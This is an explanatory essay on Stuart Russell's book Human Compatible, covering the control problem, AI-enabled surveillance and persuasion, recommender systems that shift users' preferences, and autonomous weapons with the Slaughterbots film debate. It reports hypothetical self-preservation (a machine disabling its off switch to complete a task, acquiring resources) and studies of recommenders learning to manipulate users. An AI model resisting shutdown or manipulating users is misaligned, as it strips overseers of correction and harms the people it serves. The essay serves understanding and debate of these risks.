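# Misuse, autonomous weapons and human enfeeblement in Stuart Russell's Human Compatible

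## The book and the place it gives to risks other than misaligned objectives

*Human Compatible* is a book by the British computer scientist Stuart Russell about how people might keep control of artificial intelligence (AI). Viking published it in the United States in October 2019, with the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Its main subject is the danger from very capable machines that pursue the wrong goal. Russell also warns of harms that can occur even if machines don't pursue the wrong goal: governments that watch and steer their citizens, weapons that select and attack people without a human decision, and a slow loss of human skill as machines take over work and decisions.

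Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, spent decades building the technology he now warns about. According to Time's profile *Stuart Russell*, he studied physics at Oxford, took a doctorate at Stanford and made foundational contributions to AI. Students know him best for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig that first appeared in 1995. Its last section is titled "What If We Do Succeed?", and on page 2 of *Human Compatible* Russell concedes that the section reached no firm conclusions. By 2013 he had decided that the question was possibly the most important one facing humanity. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell and his staff write in *Progress Report* (2023) that its objective is to reorient AI research "towards provably beneficial systems".

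### The control problem and Russell's answer

Russell objects to what he calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective, build a machine that optimises it, and let the machine run. On page 10 he notes that other fields use the same scheme: control engineers minimise a cost function, economists design policies to maximise utility or profit, and statisticians minimise a loss. The scheme works if the objective is complete and correct, or if someone can easily reset the machine. In an example of failure on page 138, someone asks a future superintelligent machine to counter the acidification of the oceans. The machine develops a catalyst for a very fast reaction between ocean and atmosphere, which restores the water's pH but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, and humanity suffocates. The machine fulfilled the request, which didn't mention oxygen. A page or so later,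 Russell generalises that an optimiser will often push whatever the objective omits to an extreme value.

The control problem is how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. If a weak machine has a bad objective, its owner can switch it off, correct the objective and try again. A more capable machine may prevent this, and Russell explains why without assuming malice or a survival instinct. As he writes on page 141, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine told to fetch coffee will fail if someone turns it off first, so disabling the switch becomes a step in the task. Almost any fixed objective leads to the same step, and usually to acquiring money and computing power as well. Russell compares the position people might end up in with that of gorillas, whose future now depends on what a more intelligent species will allow.

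Russell's alternative is what he calls a provably beneficial machine, which he sums up in three principles on page 173. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. "Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. The uncertainty keeps the machine under control. A machine with a fixed and certain objective has no reason to heed somebody shouting at it to stop, but an uncertain one can treat a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that it is about to do something the person does not want. Since its only objective is to serve the person, it then has a positive incentive to let the person switch it off. Russell addresses the principles to researchers as a guide to design, and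 says on page 172 that they are not laws for the machines to follow.

### Where the other risks sit

The book has three parts. Chapters 1 to 3 explain intelligence and where AI research might lead, chapters 4 to 6 deal with the problems, and chapters 7 to 10 present Russell's proposal. In the preface (page xii), he writes that in the middle part he will focus "in particular on the problem of control". But that part opens with chapter 4, "Misuses of AI" (pages 103 to 131), which comes before any full account of the control problem.

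The remaining material is near the end, in Chapter 10, "Problem Solved?". On its first page, Russell supposes that provably beneficial machines work as he hopes, then names two ways things could still go badly. Villains might get round the safeguards, or people might find themselves "gradually enfeebled" as they entrust knowledge and skill to machines. He returns to both in the last four pages of the main text.

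| Subject | Pages in the book | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, control of behaviour, false information | 103–110 | about 7 pages |
| Autonomous weapons | 110–113 | about 3 |
| The loss of work to machines | 113–124 | about 11 |
| Machines in other human roles | 124–131 | about 7 |
| Misuse and enfeeblement, in chapter 10 | 253–256 | about 4 |
| The control problem, the debate about it and the proposed remedy (chapters 5–9) | 132–245 | 114 |

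The other risks get about 32 of the main text's 256 pages, compared with 114 for misaligned objectives. These page counts don't show that Russell thinks the other risks are only about a third as important, or less.

Of the 114 pages, only the 13 in chapter 5 set out why superintelligent machines might escape control. Chapter 6 takes 26 pages to answer people who deny the problem, change the subject or propose a quick fix, and chapters 7 to 9 take 75 to explain the remedy and its complications. Counting only the pages that describe what could go wrong, chapter 4 is more than twice as long as chapter 5. The comparison is rough, because chapter 1 has a few pages on control and chapter 4 contains some remedies of its own, such as professional standards for fact-checkers. The other risks have no counterpart to chapters 7 to 9. Russell offers a research programme against misaligned objectives,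 which needs a lot of explaining, but he has no comparable technical proposal against a surveillance state.

Chapter 6 suggests another reason for the imbalance. Many AI researchers in 2019 dismissed the control problem, so Russell had to argue that it existed, which he did not have to do for secret police or military drones.

The length of each discussion also doesn't reflect Russell's expertise or commitment. The longest part of chapter 4 is about work, though on page 113 he calls himself "by no means qualified to opine" on what is a matter for economists. Autonomous weapons get three pages, though he had campaigned against them for years and had helped to make a film about them. Two of his four BBC Reith Lectures in 2021 were about AI in warfare and AI in the economy, subjects that fill about 14 pages of the book. As far as anyone can tell, his opinions were the same, but he divided his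 material quite differently for the lectures.

His explicit statements are better evidence of how he ranks the risks, and they put control first. In the preface he says the book's purpose is to explain why the arrival of superior machine intelligence could end human history, and how people can prevent that. On page 113 he writes that the existential risk from AI, meaning the risk to humanity's survival, "does not come primarily from simple-minded killer robots". He is ranking the dangers by the worst they could do, not by how likely they are or how soon they will arrive. Russell plainly thought misuse would come sooner. He opens chapter 4 by predicting that the chapter will probably be out of date before it reaches print, because ill-intentioned people are finding new uses for AI so quickly. He thought superhuman AI was quite unlikely within the next few years.

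The 2023 British reissue keeps this layout. *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, dates it to 28 September 2023 and mentions a new cover and an afterword. Penguin's page for the book lists the paperback at 384 pages. The ten chapters keep their old page numbers. The addition is "Afterword: 2023", on pages 297 to 322, which a new sentence in the preface describes as covering developments since 2019. At 26 pages, the afterword is nearly as long as chapter 4, but it is a general update, and the contents page shows no new chapter on misuse, weapons or enfeeblement.

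Russell's testimony to the US Senate in July 2023 suggests that he still put control first, but wanted the same regulatory framework to cover present harms. The summary in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) warns of catastrophic risks from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people in all areas), "up to and including human extinction", and calls for regulation that can adapt to those growing risks "while responding to present harms".

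### Three sources of harm

The title "Misuses of AI" fits only part of chapter 4. Misuse ordinarily means harm by people who intend it, such as the blackmailer and the secret policeman in the chapter's first pages, or whoever sends a weapon to kill people of a certain ethnic group. But the chapter also covers a firm that buys painting robots because they cost less than housepainters, and an airline that lets software reschedule its crews, and neither intends harm. On page 129 Russell himself says that algorithmic bias, the tendency of automated decisions to disadvantage some groups, now usually comes from the data and not from "the deliberate malfeasance of corporations". About 10 of the chapter's 29 pages concern people who mean harm. The other 18 or so are mostly about people who get the cheaper, faster or more convenient service they want.

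The harms can be grouped by their source. Russell does not group them this way himself, but his material fits the division fairly well. The first source is a bad objective, as in the oceans example, where the person giving the instruction meant well but the machine optimised something else. The second is a bad user, whose instruction the machine carries out correctly. The third is people willingly handing work and decisions to machines. They get what they ask for each time, but end up with less skill, understanding or authority than they would have wished.

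These risks differ in what would happen if the machine understood its user perfectly. The harm from a bad objective would disappear, since the machine would know even the preferences its user hadn't stated, such as wanting to breathe. The harm from a bad user would get worse, because a machine that better understood what a secret police force wanted would serve it more effectively. The harm from handing tasks over to machines might hardly change, because each request is sincere and the harm comes from their combined effect over years or across a whole population. Russell's proposal mainly aims to make machines understand what people want, so it is strongest against bad objectives, and it is unclear how much it can do about the other risks.

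The division is imprecise because "willing" describes whoever decides to bring in the machine, who is often not the person harmed by it. Russell's housepainters never agreed to any handover. In a scene from the film *Elysium* that he uses on page 127, a man pleading with a robotic parole officer has no say in whether a machine should hear his case. The clearest example of a willing handover comes only in chapter 10, where the people who stop learning what machines already know are the ones who lose the skill.

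Some systems also belong under more than one heading. Content-selection algorithms, which decide what each user of a social platform sees, appear on page 8 as Russell's first illustration of a bad objective. Companies set them to maximise clicks, and by his account the algorithms did so partly by making users' views more extreme, since people with extreme views click more predictably. The same algorithms reappear on page 105, in a discussion of advertising and wartime propaganda, as a demonstration of how well software can learn to influence a particular person. The mechanism is the same in both places, and the difference is whether anyone chose the effect. A government or party that noticed the accidental effect could set out to produce it on purpose.

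Misuse and the control problem also overlap in Russell's treatment of criminals. In chapter 4 the danger is that their tools work, so that the blackmail program finds its victim and the weapon finds its target. On page 253, where he imagines a "Dr. Evil" with access to far more capable machines, the danger "is not so much that the evil schemes would succeed" as that the villain would lose control of a badly designed system with weapons at its disposal. That may be right about superintelligent machines, but it leaves out the surveillance and weapons of chapter 4, which need nothing like superintelligence and do their damage while firmly under somebody's control.

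## The argument about surveillance and the control of behaviour

Watching a whole population requires many people to listen, read and file, but it doesn't require great intelligence. Russell opens chapter 4 with the Stasi, the secret police of communist East Germany, which did this work by hand. It kept files on most of the country's households, monitored phone calls, read letters and hid cameras in flats and hotels. Russell writes that by some estimates more than a quarter of working-age adults were informants. Estimates of the paper records run to twenty billion pages, and the incoming information began to exceed what any human organisation could process and act on. The informant figure is best treated as Russell's own, since his note on the Stasi's workforce only refers readers to Wikipedia, but his argument would hold even if the number were much smaller.

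Russell argues that AI removes the limit that labour placed on surveillance. Software can already turn speech into text, pick out key phrases and recognise faces, and it can increasingly interpret the content of what people say and do. A regime that uses the technology for control could in effect give every citizen a personal Stasi officer, day and night. In a note to chapter 3 (page 306), Russell assumes that a laptop needs a minute to process a page of text and calculates that Google's specialised hardware could read a million pages a second. At that rate, reading the Stasi's entire archive would take about five and a half hours.

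Russell adds that people in fairly free countries are also watched, mostly by companies. These companies collect and sell records of purchases, calls, locations and health, and software can combine the records into a fairly complete picture of how someone lives and will vote. Much of the data a government would need to build such a picture has therefore already been collected.

### Four ways to control people

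Surveillance gives nobody power until someone acts on the information, and the Stasi needed staff to do that as well as to collect it. On pages 104 to 106, Russell describes four ways software could take over the work of acting on it.

The crudest method of control is automated blackmail. A program reads someone's messages, finds evidence of something they should not be doing, and writes to them to extract as much money as it can. Russell thinks such programs would improve quickly through reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns to choose those that earn a higher numerical reward. A designer usually has to invent the reward, but here it can simply be the amount the victim pays. When Russell suggested to a computer security expert in early 2015 that this might soon be feasible, the expert laughed and said it was already happening. The first blackmail bot to be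 widely publicised, Delilah, was revealed in July 2016. Russell doesn't say that Delilah learned from the money it collected, so the case supports his claim that automated blackmail existed, but not that it was improving in the way he feared.

A subtler method is to change what people believe. Advertisers and propagandists have always tried this, but Russell says software gives them two new abilities. It can track what a person reads, likes and probably knows, and tailor a message to have the most effect on that person and arouse the least disbelief. It can also record whether the person opened the message, how long they spent on it and which links they followed, and use this to adjust the next one. In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2022), Russell put more weight on repetition, saying that hundreds of nudges a day, over many days, can greatly change a person's beliefs and preferences.

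False content can influence people without being tailored to them. Russell expected that deepfakes, realistic video or audio of people doing things they never did, would soon take little more than a verbal description to make. Bot armies, meaning millions of automatically controlled false identities, can post billions of comments and recommendations that drown out honest contributions. They also harm online marketplaces such as eBay and Amazon by faking the ratings that buyers rely on.

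In the last method, the state scores its citizens' behaviour and rewards or punishes them by the score, without trying to deceive them. Russell points out that this reverses the usual roles, because the people become the reinforcement learning algorithms and the state trains them. An official, he says, could arrive at the idea in good faith. The official could reason that everyone would be better off if people behaved well, loved their country and contributed to its progress, and that because technology can measure all of this, a system of monitoring and rewards would benefit everyone.

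### What is wrong with scoring citizens

Russell first objects that people under constant monitoring and coercion may be miserable even if their society looks harmonious. He also argues that rewarding kindness with points undermines it, because a kind act becomes a way to earn points and the person who receives it knows this. Visiting a sick friend in hospital would have no more moral or emotional meaning than stopping at a red light.

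He then cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control people. His example, in a note on page 309, is the *US News & World Report* college ranking, which used professors' salaries as a sign of their quality. Salaries may once have correlated with quality, but counting them in the ranking gave universities a reason to raise them whether or not the teaching was better. The correlation tended to disappear, and students paid for the raises. If a state awarded points for hospital visits, people would make more of them, and the number of visits would stop indicating how much anyone cared.

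Russell himself identifies this as the failure of the standard model. The government takes the engineer's place and writes down an objective, the citizens take the machine's place and optimise it, and whatever the score omits is sacrificed, like the oxygen in the oceans example. This objection works only against a government that wants real virtue. A government that wants obedience can measure its goal almost exactly, because that goal is outward conformity. Goodhart's law therefore gives a successor to the Stasi very little reason to stop, though it does give one to the well-meaning official in Russell's reconstruction.

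Finally, Russell objects that a successful society may need many kinds of people who contribute in different ways, and a uniform measure of virtue leaves no room for them. Like the objection about psychological harm, this one would hold even if the score measured exactly what the government intended.

### The claim that algorithms change their users

Unlike the cases so far, Russell's best-known claim about influence, on pages 8 and 9, doesn't involve anyone who means to control people. It concerns the content-selection algorithms on social media and their drift towards extreme views. An algorithm can raise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown, by finding items the user likes or by changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell says the algorithms arrived at the second method. He lists the consequences as a resurgence of fascism,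 the dissolution of the social contract behind the world's democracies, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, with "a helping hand from some humans".

He offers no evidence for the political effects in that passage, but he does offer a mechanism, which he develops on page 139. There are two ways to change what people do. One is to change their circumstances, by offering money or pointing a gun, which is expensive and difficult for a computer. The other is to change their expectations and objectives, which is much easier for software that spends hours a day with someone and controls what they read and watch. A future machine told to cut energy use might gradually persuade people to have fewer children. Present algorithms do nothing so deliberate, and Russell says they don't even know, in any meaningful sense, that humans exist.

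Whether an algorithm has any reason to change its users depends on how far ahead its objective reaches. Suppose a user clicks on half of what a platform shows. Some other material would get clicks only 30% of the time, but after ten rounds of it the user's tastes would have shifted, and from then on the user would click on 80% of what appeared. Over 100 rounds, the totals are:

- leaving the user alone: 100 × 0.5 = 50 clicks
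- shifting the user first: 10 × 0.3 + 90 × 0.8 = 75 clicks

Shifting the user produces a net gain in clicks from the seventeenth round. A system that maximises total clicks over 100 rounds will therefore shift the user, provided it has tried the unpopular material often enough to discover the later gain. A system that looks only one step ahead never will, because in every round it chooses a 50% chance of a click over a 30% chance.

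Many systems fall in between, because they give later clicks less weight than immediate ones. Suppose each click is worth a fraction γ of a click one round earlier, and the rounds go on indefinitely. The system loses 0.2 clicks a round for ten rounds and gains 0.3 a round afterwards, so shifting the user increases the weighted total of clicks only if 0.3γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.2(1 − γ¹⁰), which requires γ to be above about 0.91.

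A one-step system can still change people by accident. If the material that shifted the user's tastes had had a 55% click rate from the start, the system would have shown it for that reason alone, and the user would still have changed. But such a system cannot accept fewer clicks now to make the user more profitable later, which is the part of Russell's claim that sounds like manipulation.

### Which kind the platforms used

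Russell acknowledges this condition in an endnote on page 299, where he writes that a simple supervised learning algorithm, one that predicts clicks from past examples, may not have the effect unless it sits inside an A/B testing framework. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of its software to different users and keeps the version that does better. Suppose neither version in the example above looks ahead, but one happens to show the unpopular material for the first ten rounds. If the test runs for 100 rounds, that version wins by 75 clicks to 50. The company has then selected software that changes users, though no person or algorithm planned this.

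Experiments with a more elaborate kind of selection support him. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small test problems in which a program could score better either by doing its task well or by changing the situation it would face later. Ordinary one-step learners generally stuck to the task. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Under this selection, the learners often began to change their later situation to score better, although each one's objective had not changed. In a simulated news service, the selection made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Moving the learners between different groups of users, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused, solved the problem in the small tests but did not work well in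 the news service.

Russell is less careful in the main text than in the endnote. On page 139 he refers without qualification to the "reinforcement learning algorithms" that optimise click-through on social media. Yet Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, write that recommenders had traditionally been myopic, aiming at users' current desires. They describe optimising for long-term engagement, usually by reinforcement learning, as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, likewise say that Facebook had begun to adopt such methods. Stray and Hadfield (2023), in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, still describe recommenders as largely driven by predictions of what each person will click,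 like, share or buy.

The typical feed in 2019 was therefore probably the kind that Russell's endnote partly exempts, though companies may have been running A/B tests on it and starting to add some reinforcement learning. The effect he describes could plausibly have come from accidental drift or selection by testing, but that doesn't justify his unqualified claim on page 8 that the solution is to change the user.

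### Simulations of the effect

Kasirzadeh and Evans wanted to know whether a system that does look ahead would find the strategy by itself. They cite Russell's claim and call the behaviour user tampering. In their formal argument, a recommendation affects the user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks are the system's reward. A system can learn to tamper wherever this causal chain exists and changing opinions raises the reward. They ran a simulation to test whether a system actually learns to do so.

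In each run a recommender offered a simulated user thirty political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The researchers assumed that users who see articles from the opposing side become more attached to their own, an effect that some studies of social media have found. Reinforcement learning produced a strategy in three stages. The system spent roughly the first quarter of the run finding out which side a user was on, and in the second quarter it showed mostly articles from the other side, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half it showed articles from the user's own side, since the user was now more partisan. It left centrists alone because it could not shift them.

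A much cruder rule, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had done best, collected about as many clicks. Manipulation brought the system almost no extra clicks in this simulation, but repeated training still produced it. A company could therefore end up manipulating its users even if it gained little from doing so.

Carroll, Russell and colleagues measured how far different recommenders shift users' tastes and tried to limit the shift. They represented a user's tastes as a direction and made simulated users' choices less random for some tastes than for others, which builds in Russell's idea that predictable users are worth more. They scored the chosen items separately by the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

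| Recommender | Engagement by tastes at the time | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system scored highest on engagement, the only one of these measures that an ordinary platform would record. Its users came to choose things that had no value by their original tastes. The one-step system pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly, which fits the point about accidental drift. The researchers built the penalised version by adding the other two scores to the objective with equal weight, and its users stayed much closer to their original tastes. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is 30% compared with the unpenalised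 long-term system, which a company that depends on advertising would probably consider large.

Both simulations show what can happen under assumptions that make it possible. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-term system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. They also write that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Russell, a co-author of the paper, had linked the algorithms to the resurgence of fascism in his book three years earlier. Only trials with real users can show how large the effect is.

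Even a complete measurement would not settle which changes are bad. On pages 243 to 245 Russell rejects the rule that machines must never alter human preferences, because any useful household robot would alter them by its presence. He suggests that machines should instead learn which processes of preference change people accept. Travel, debate and solitary thought might qualify, since people don't undertake them to reach a particular opinion. He also recognises that anyone who understood how preferences form well enough to prevent accidental changes would be tempted to engineer deliberate ones, and he urges extreme caution.

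*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) expresses the difficulty mathematically. A standard decision problem scores every step with one reward function, R. The paper replaces R with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ stands for what the person currently wants, which the machine's actions can change. The same step may then score badly by what the person wanted before the change and well by what they want after it, and the mathematics gives no rule for which score should count. The paper finds that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence when what people want can change in this way.

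### A right to mental security

On page 107 Russell proposes that everyone should have a right to mental security, "the right to live in a largely true information environment". He models it on physical security, which Article 3 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already protects. People tend to believe their eyes and ears and to trust family, friends, teachers and some of the media, so they have little defence against technology that produces convincing falsehoods.

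Russell's proposal fits deepfakes and bot armies well, but it does much less about a feed that changes someone's views by selecting accurate articles. It does nothing about blackmail, which usually works because the secret is true. Chapter 4 offers no remedy for the surveillance it begins with.

The right also conflicts with Article 19 of the Declaration, which protects the freedom to impart information and ideas through any media and does not require the information to be true. Russell takes this to mean that anyone in the world has a right to give anyone else false information. He thinks democracies are justified in fearing government control of speech but naive to trust that the truth will win in the end. Germany had gone further than most with its Network Enforcement Act, which requires platforms to remove banned hate speech and fake news. Russell reports considerable criticism of the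 law as unworkable and undemocratic, and notes that it penalises the platform but not the person who posted the falsehood.

Russell's own remedies mostly try to avoid censorship. Reputation is circular, because people trust a source when other trusted sources vouch for it, and enough false information can make reliable sources look unreliable and unreliable ones look reliable. Some supposed fact-checking sites had already declared lies to be true. A few sources that are reliably right would help, because one certain fact can discredit any number of sources that contradict it. Russell's model is the notary, a licensed and disinterested person who certifies legal and property documents in many countries. In the City of London, a company of scriveners has done this since 1373. He would like fact-checkers to acquire similar standards, qualifications and licences. However, notaries certify facts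 such as who signed a deed, and much political argument is about matters that nobody could certify in that way.

Another remedy is to deter falsehood, either financially or by law. Some hotel sites accept reviews only from people who booked and paid for a room there. Their ratings are far less biased than those on sites open to anyone, because a fake review costs the price of a room. This works where a statement is tied to a purchase, but Russell doesn't explain what would work for claims about a politician. He is generally wary of legal penalties, since "no one wants a Ministry of Truth", but makes an exception for fabricated audio and video of real people. Many countries and US states already forbid recording a phone call without permission, and he thinks it should at least be possible to punish someone for fabricating one.

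Russell finds some encouragement in people's motives. Almost nobody knowingly wants to be lied to, so people of every political persuasion have a reason to use tools that detect lies. Nobody wants to be known as a liar either, so news organisations that care about their reputation have a reason to sign up to codes of conduct. Platforms could then let readers filter out sources that haven't signed up. But the anonymous owner of a million fake accounts has no reputation to lose, and Russell's penalties would apply to that person only if someone could identify them.

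## The argument about autonomous weapons and the Slaughterbots film

On page 110 Russell turns from false information to weapons. While surveillance and persuasion alarm him because software can learn so much about each person, he fears autonomous weapons mainly because a few people could use them to kill a great many.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Russell writes that the United Nations defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that "locate, select, and eliminate human targets without human intervention". He gives no source, and the UN had not agreed on a definition. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2015) reported that governments and campaigners at UN talks held "widely divergent" ideas of autonomy. Some thought existing weapons qualified, while the United Kingdom said that autonomous weapons "do not and may never" exist. Governments were still proposing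 criteria in April 2018, when Germany said at the talks that a weapon had to be able to learn and develop self-awareness to count as autonomous. Russell mentions the German statement and says it makes as much sense as refusing to call something a missile unless it flies faster than light.

The definition of an autonomous weapon decides what a ban would cover. When AI researchers asked the British government to consider a ban, the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, replied in 2016 that fully autonomous systems did not exist and might never do so. He added that it was too soon to ban something "we simply cannot define". Yet Russell (2022) recalls that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered some degree of autonomy "probably achievable now" in some scenarios. In evidence to a committee of the UK Parliament, Russell explained that Britain set a much higher standard for autonomy than anyone else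 did. A British promise never to build autonomous weapons could therefore still allow the government to build weapons that Russell considers autonomous.

For Russell, an autonomous weapon needs no more autonomy than a chess program, which is told to win and then decides by itself where to move and which enemy pieces to take. In his 2022 article he adds that the weapon's choice depends on what appears on its camera, which the operator can't know when sending it out. The operator supplies a description of the target, and the weapon finds people or objects that match it.

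By that standard, such weapons already existed in 2019. Russell's clearest example is Israel's Harop, a flying weapon with a ten-foot wingspan and a fifty-pound warhead. It circles an area for up to six hours, searching for anything that meets a given criterion, such as looking like a tank or emitting a signal like that of anti-aircraft radar, and destroys it. But the Harop doesn't fit the definition Russell has just quoted, because it attacks equipment rather than "human targets", though people may well be inside the tank.

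His other main example is Perdix, a small American drone that carried no weapons. In a 2016 test, the US Defense Department released 103 of them from three Navy fighter jets in flight, and it described them as "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain". The Harop could choose a target and destroy it, but it was large and made for use against military hardware. Russell fears a weapon that combines this ability with Perdix's small size and large numbers, and that hunts people. He thought engineers could produce one "in fairly short order". A user could send it after anyone of a certain age, sex or skin colour, anyone in a certain uniform, or one person recognised by their face. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes the same weapon as a combination of the swarms that several countries are developing and the autonomous guns that some already have.

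### Weapons that need no operators

Russell thinks it is pretty obvious that machines should not decide to kill people, but he doubts that this will persuade governments intent on strategic superiority. He expects them to give more weight to the argument that autonomous weapons are scalable and therefore potential weapons of mass destruction.

In computer science, a process is scalable if doing a million times more of it takes little more than a million times more hardware. Google answers about five billion searches a day with millions of computers, but it doesn't need millions of employees. A rifle needs someone to fire it and a remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, so anyone who wants to use a million of them at once must recruit, train and feed about a million people, and get them to kill. Autonomous weapons don't need operators, so someone could use a million of them just by buying them.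 In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell said that once a machine can make the decision to kill, "you can have as much death as you want", and he compared the software to a loop that repeats an instruction a billion times.

The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) had already argued that the strategic effect of autonomous weapons comes more from their scalability than from any superiority in combat. Russell told Crowder that an attacker would also be fine with a small drone of this kind working half the time, which makes it easier to build than a self-driving car.

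For an attacker, such weapons would also have advantages over nuclear weapons and carpet bombing because they leave property intact and can kill selectively. An occupying army could kill only the people likely to threaten it. A regime could exterminate an entire ethnic group, or the followers of a religion if their dress identifies them. The same selectivity that could help armies meet their duty to spare civilians would also let an attacker target them.

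People disagree about whether weapons that can select their victims would make mass killing more likely. In an online exchange, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, one side argues that singling out people supposedly "worthy of killing" would ease the qualms that hold attackers back. The other replies that states go to war over national interests, and that any such effect is small compared with the harm that precise weapons avoid. The reply seems right about wars between states, but it has less force against Russell's examples of the occupier and the persecutor, who want particular people dead.

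Russell is also troubled that autonomous weapons lack a clear threshold. Any use of a nuclear weapon would be cataclysmic, and the world has avoided crossing that line since 1945, often by sheer luck. Attacks with autonomous weapons could grow gradually from a hundred casualties to a hundred thousand without ever crossing a line that everyone recognises. The threat of such attacks would be enough to terrorise a population.

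Russell ranks autonomous weapons below the control problem because they would not end humanity. They could be less intelligent than a self-driving car, and nobody would send them to take over the world. But he adds that a superintelligent machine in conflict with people could arm itself by turning such weapons into extensions of its own control system. Large stocks of them would then make a loss of control more dangerous, even if they did nothing to cause it.

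### The film

Russell had found this argument hard to get across. He told Crowder about a meeting at which a very senior US Defense Department official assured him that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films. Russell reasoned that if this official had no idea what the campaigners were talking about, probably nobody else did either, and that a video would make it clear.

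Russell wrote a one-page outline for the film, but little of it survived. The production company, Space Digital, came up with the idea of a sales presentation, and its team probably came up with the name "Slaughterbots" too. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, paid for the film, and Stewart Sugg directed it. Every drone in it is computer-generated.

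The film lasts just under eight minutes. The head of an invented company, StratoEnergetics, walks on stage with a drone that fits in his palm. It dodges his attempts to catch it, recognises a mannequin's face and blows a hole in its skull. He tells the audience that nuclear weapons are now obsolete and that a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the technology to murder members of Congress and, later, student activists. At the end Russell appears and says the film shows the results of combining and miniaturising technologies that already exist.

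The institute released *Slaughterbots* on 12 November 2017, and campaigners showed it that month in Geneva at a meeting of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts was holding its first talks on autonomous weapons there. The film had more than two million views within weeks. According to *Drone Swarms*, a study published by the US government, it had passed 70 million views across social media by the end of 2018.

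People already disagreed about how soon such weapons could exist. In his 2022 article Russell complains that Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners had put them 20 to 30 years away, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". He told Crowder in 2017 that a good team could take a few months to make a drone that would fly into a building, find a particular person and hand them a rose. He guessed that a wartime crash programme could deliver a mass-produced weapon in less than two years.

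The palm-sized weapon took longer to develop than the shorter of these estimates suggested. According to a 2022 World Economic Forum article, only fairly large quadcopters, about half a metre across, could then carry the processing and power needed for full autonomy, but specialised chips were expected to shrink them to a few centimetres. Russell's two-year guess depended on a crash programme that nobody is known to have run, so the delay doesn't refute it.

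A sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, followed at the end of 2021. Jones (2021), writing for the institute in *Special Newsletter*, describes a future in which armies and any other group that wants to attack a person or a population choose these weapons first. Jones acknowledges that some critics had called the first film's scenario unrealistic.

### Scharre's objections

The best-known of those critics was Paul Scharre of CNAS, a former US Army Ranger who had led the working group behind the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017, he wrote that the film worked very well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban.

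Scharre agreed that the basic technology existed. He objected to what the film takes for granted about governments, defences and terrorists. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his list of four assumptions, which he rated between questionable and "completely fanciful":

- governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction
- no effective defences exist against them
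- governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists
- terrorists are able to launch large, coordinated attacks

Russell answered in the same magazine in January 2018, with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), by a blogger, reproduces long passages of their response.

They pointed out that the Switchblade, an American drone designed to kill people, with a wingspan of 0.6 metres, was already in mass production. Its users could easily turn it against civilians, and the maker of its warhead advertised it as "fully scalable". It still needed a radio link to an operator, but a Defense Department programme called CODE was developing ways for drones to work together with little or no radio contact. They argued that once this succeeded, one person could launch thousands of drones, and production would rise steeply.

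Governments buy small lethal drones such as the Switchblade in quantity, but that doesn't show that any government wants to use them for massacres, which Scharre had questioned. The argument Russell and his co-authors make doesn't depend on this. If an army buys a hundred thousand autonomous drones to fight another army, those drones could also kill a hundred thousand civilians. The dispute is then about whether governments would use restraint and keep the drones secure, and Scharre is more confident that they would than Russell and his co-authors are.

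### How many would get through

Scharre called the film's picture of helplessness a "farce". He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that the US government was already working on ways to jam, hack, net or shoot down small drones. He argued that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. In the film, larger drones blast holes in walls for the small ones to fly through, but Scharre's answer was to use several layers of defence.

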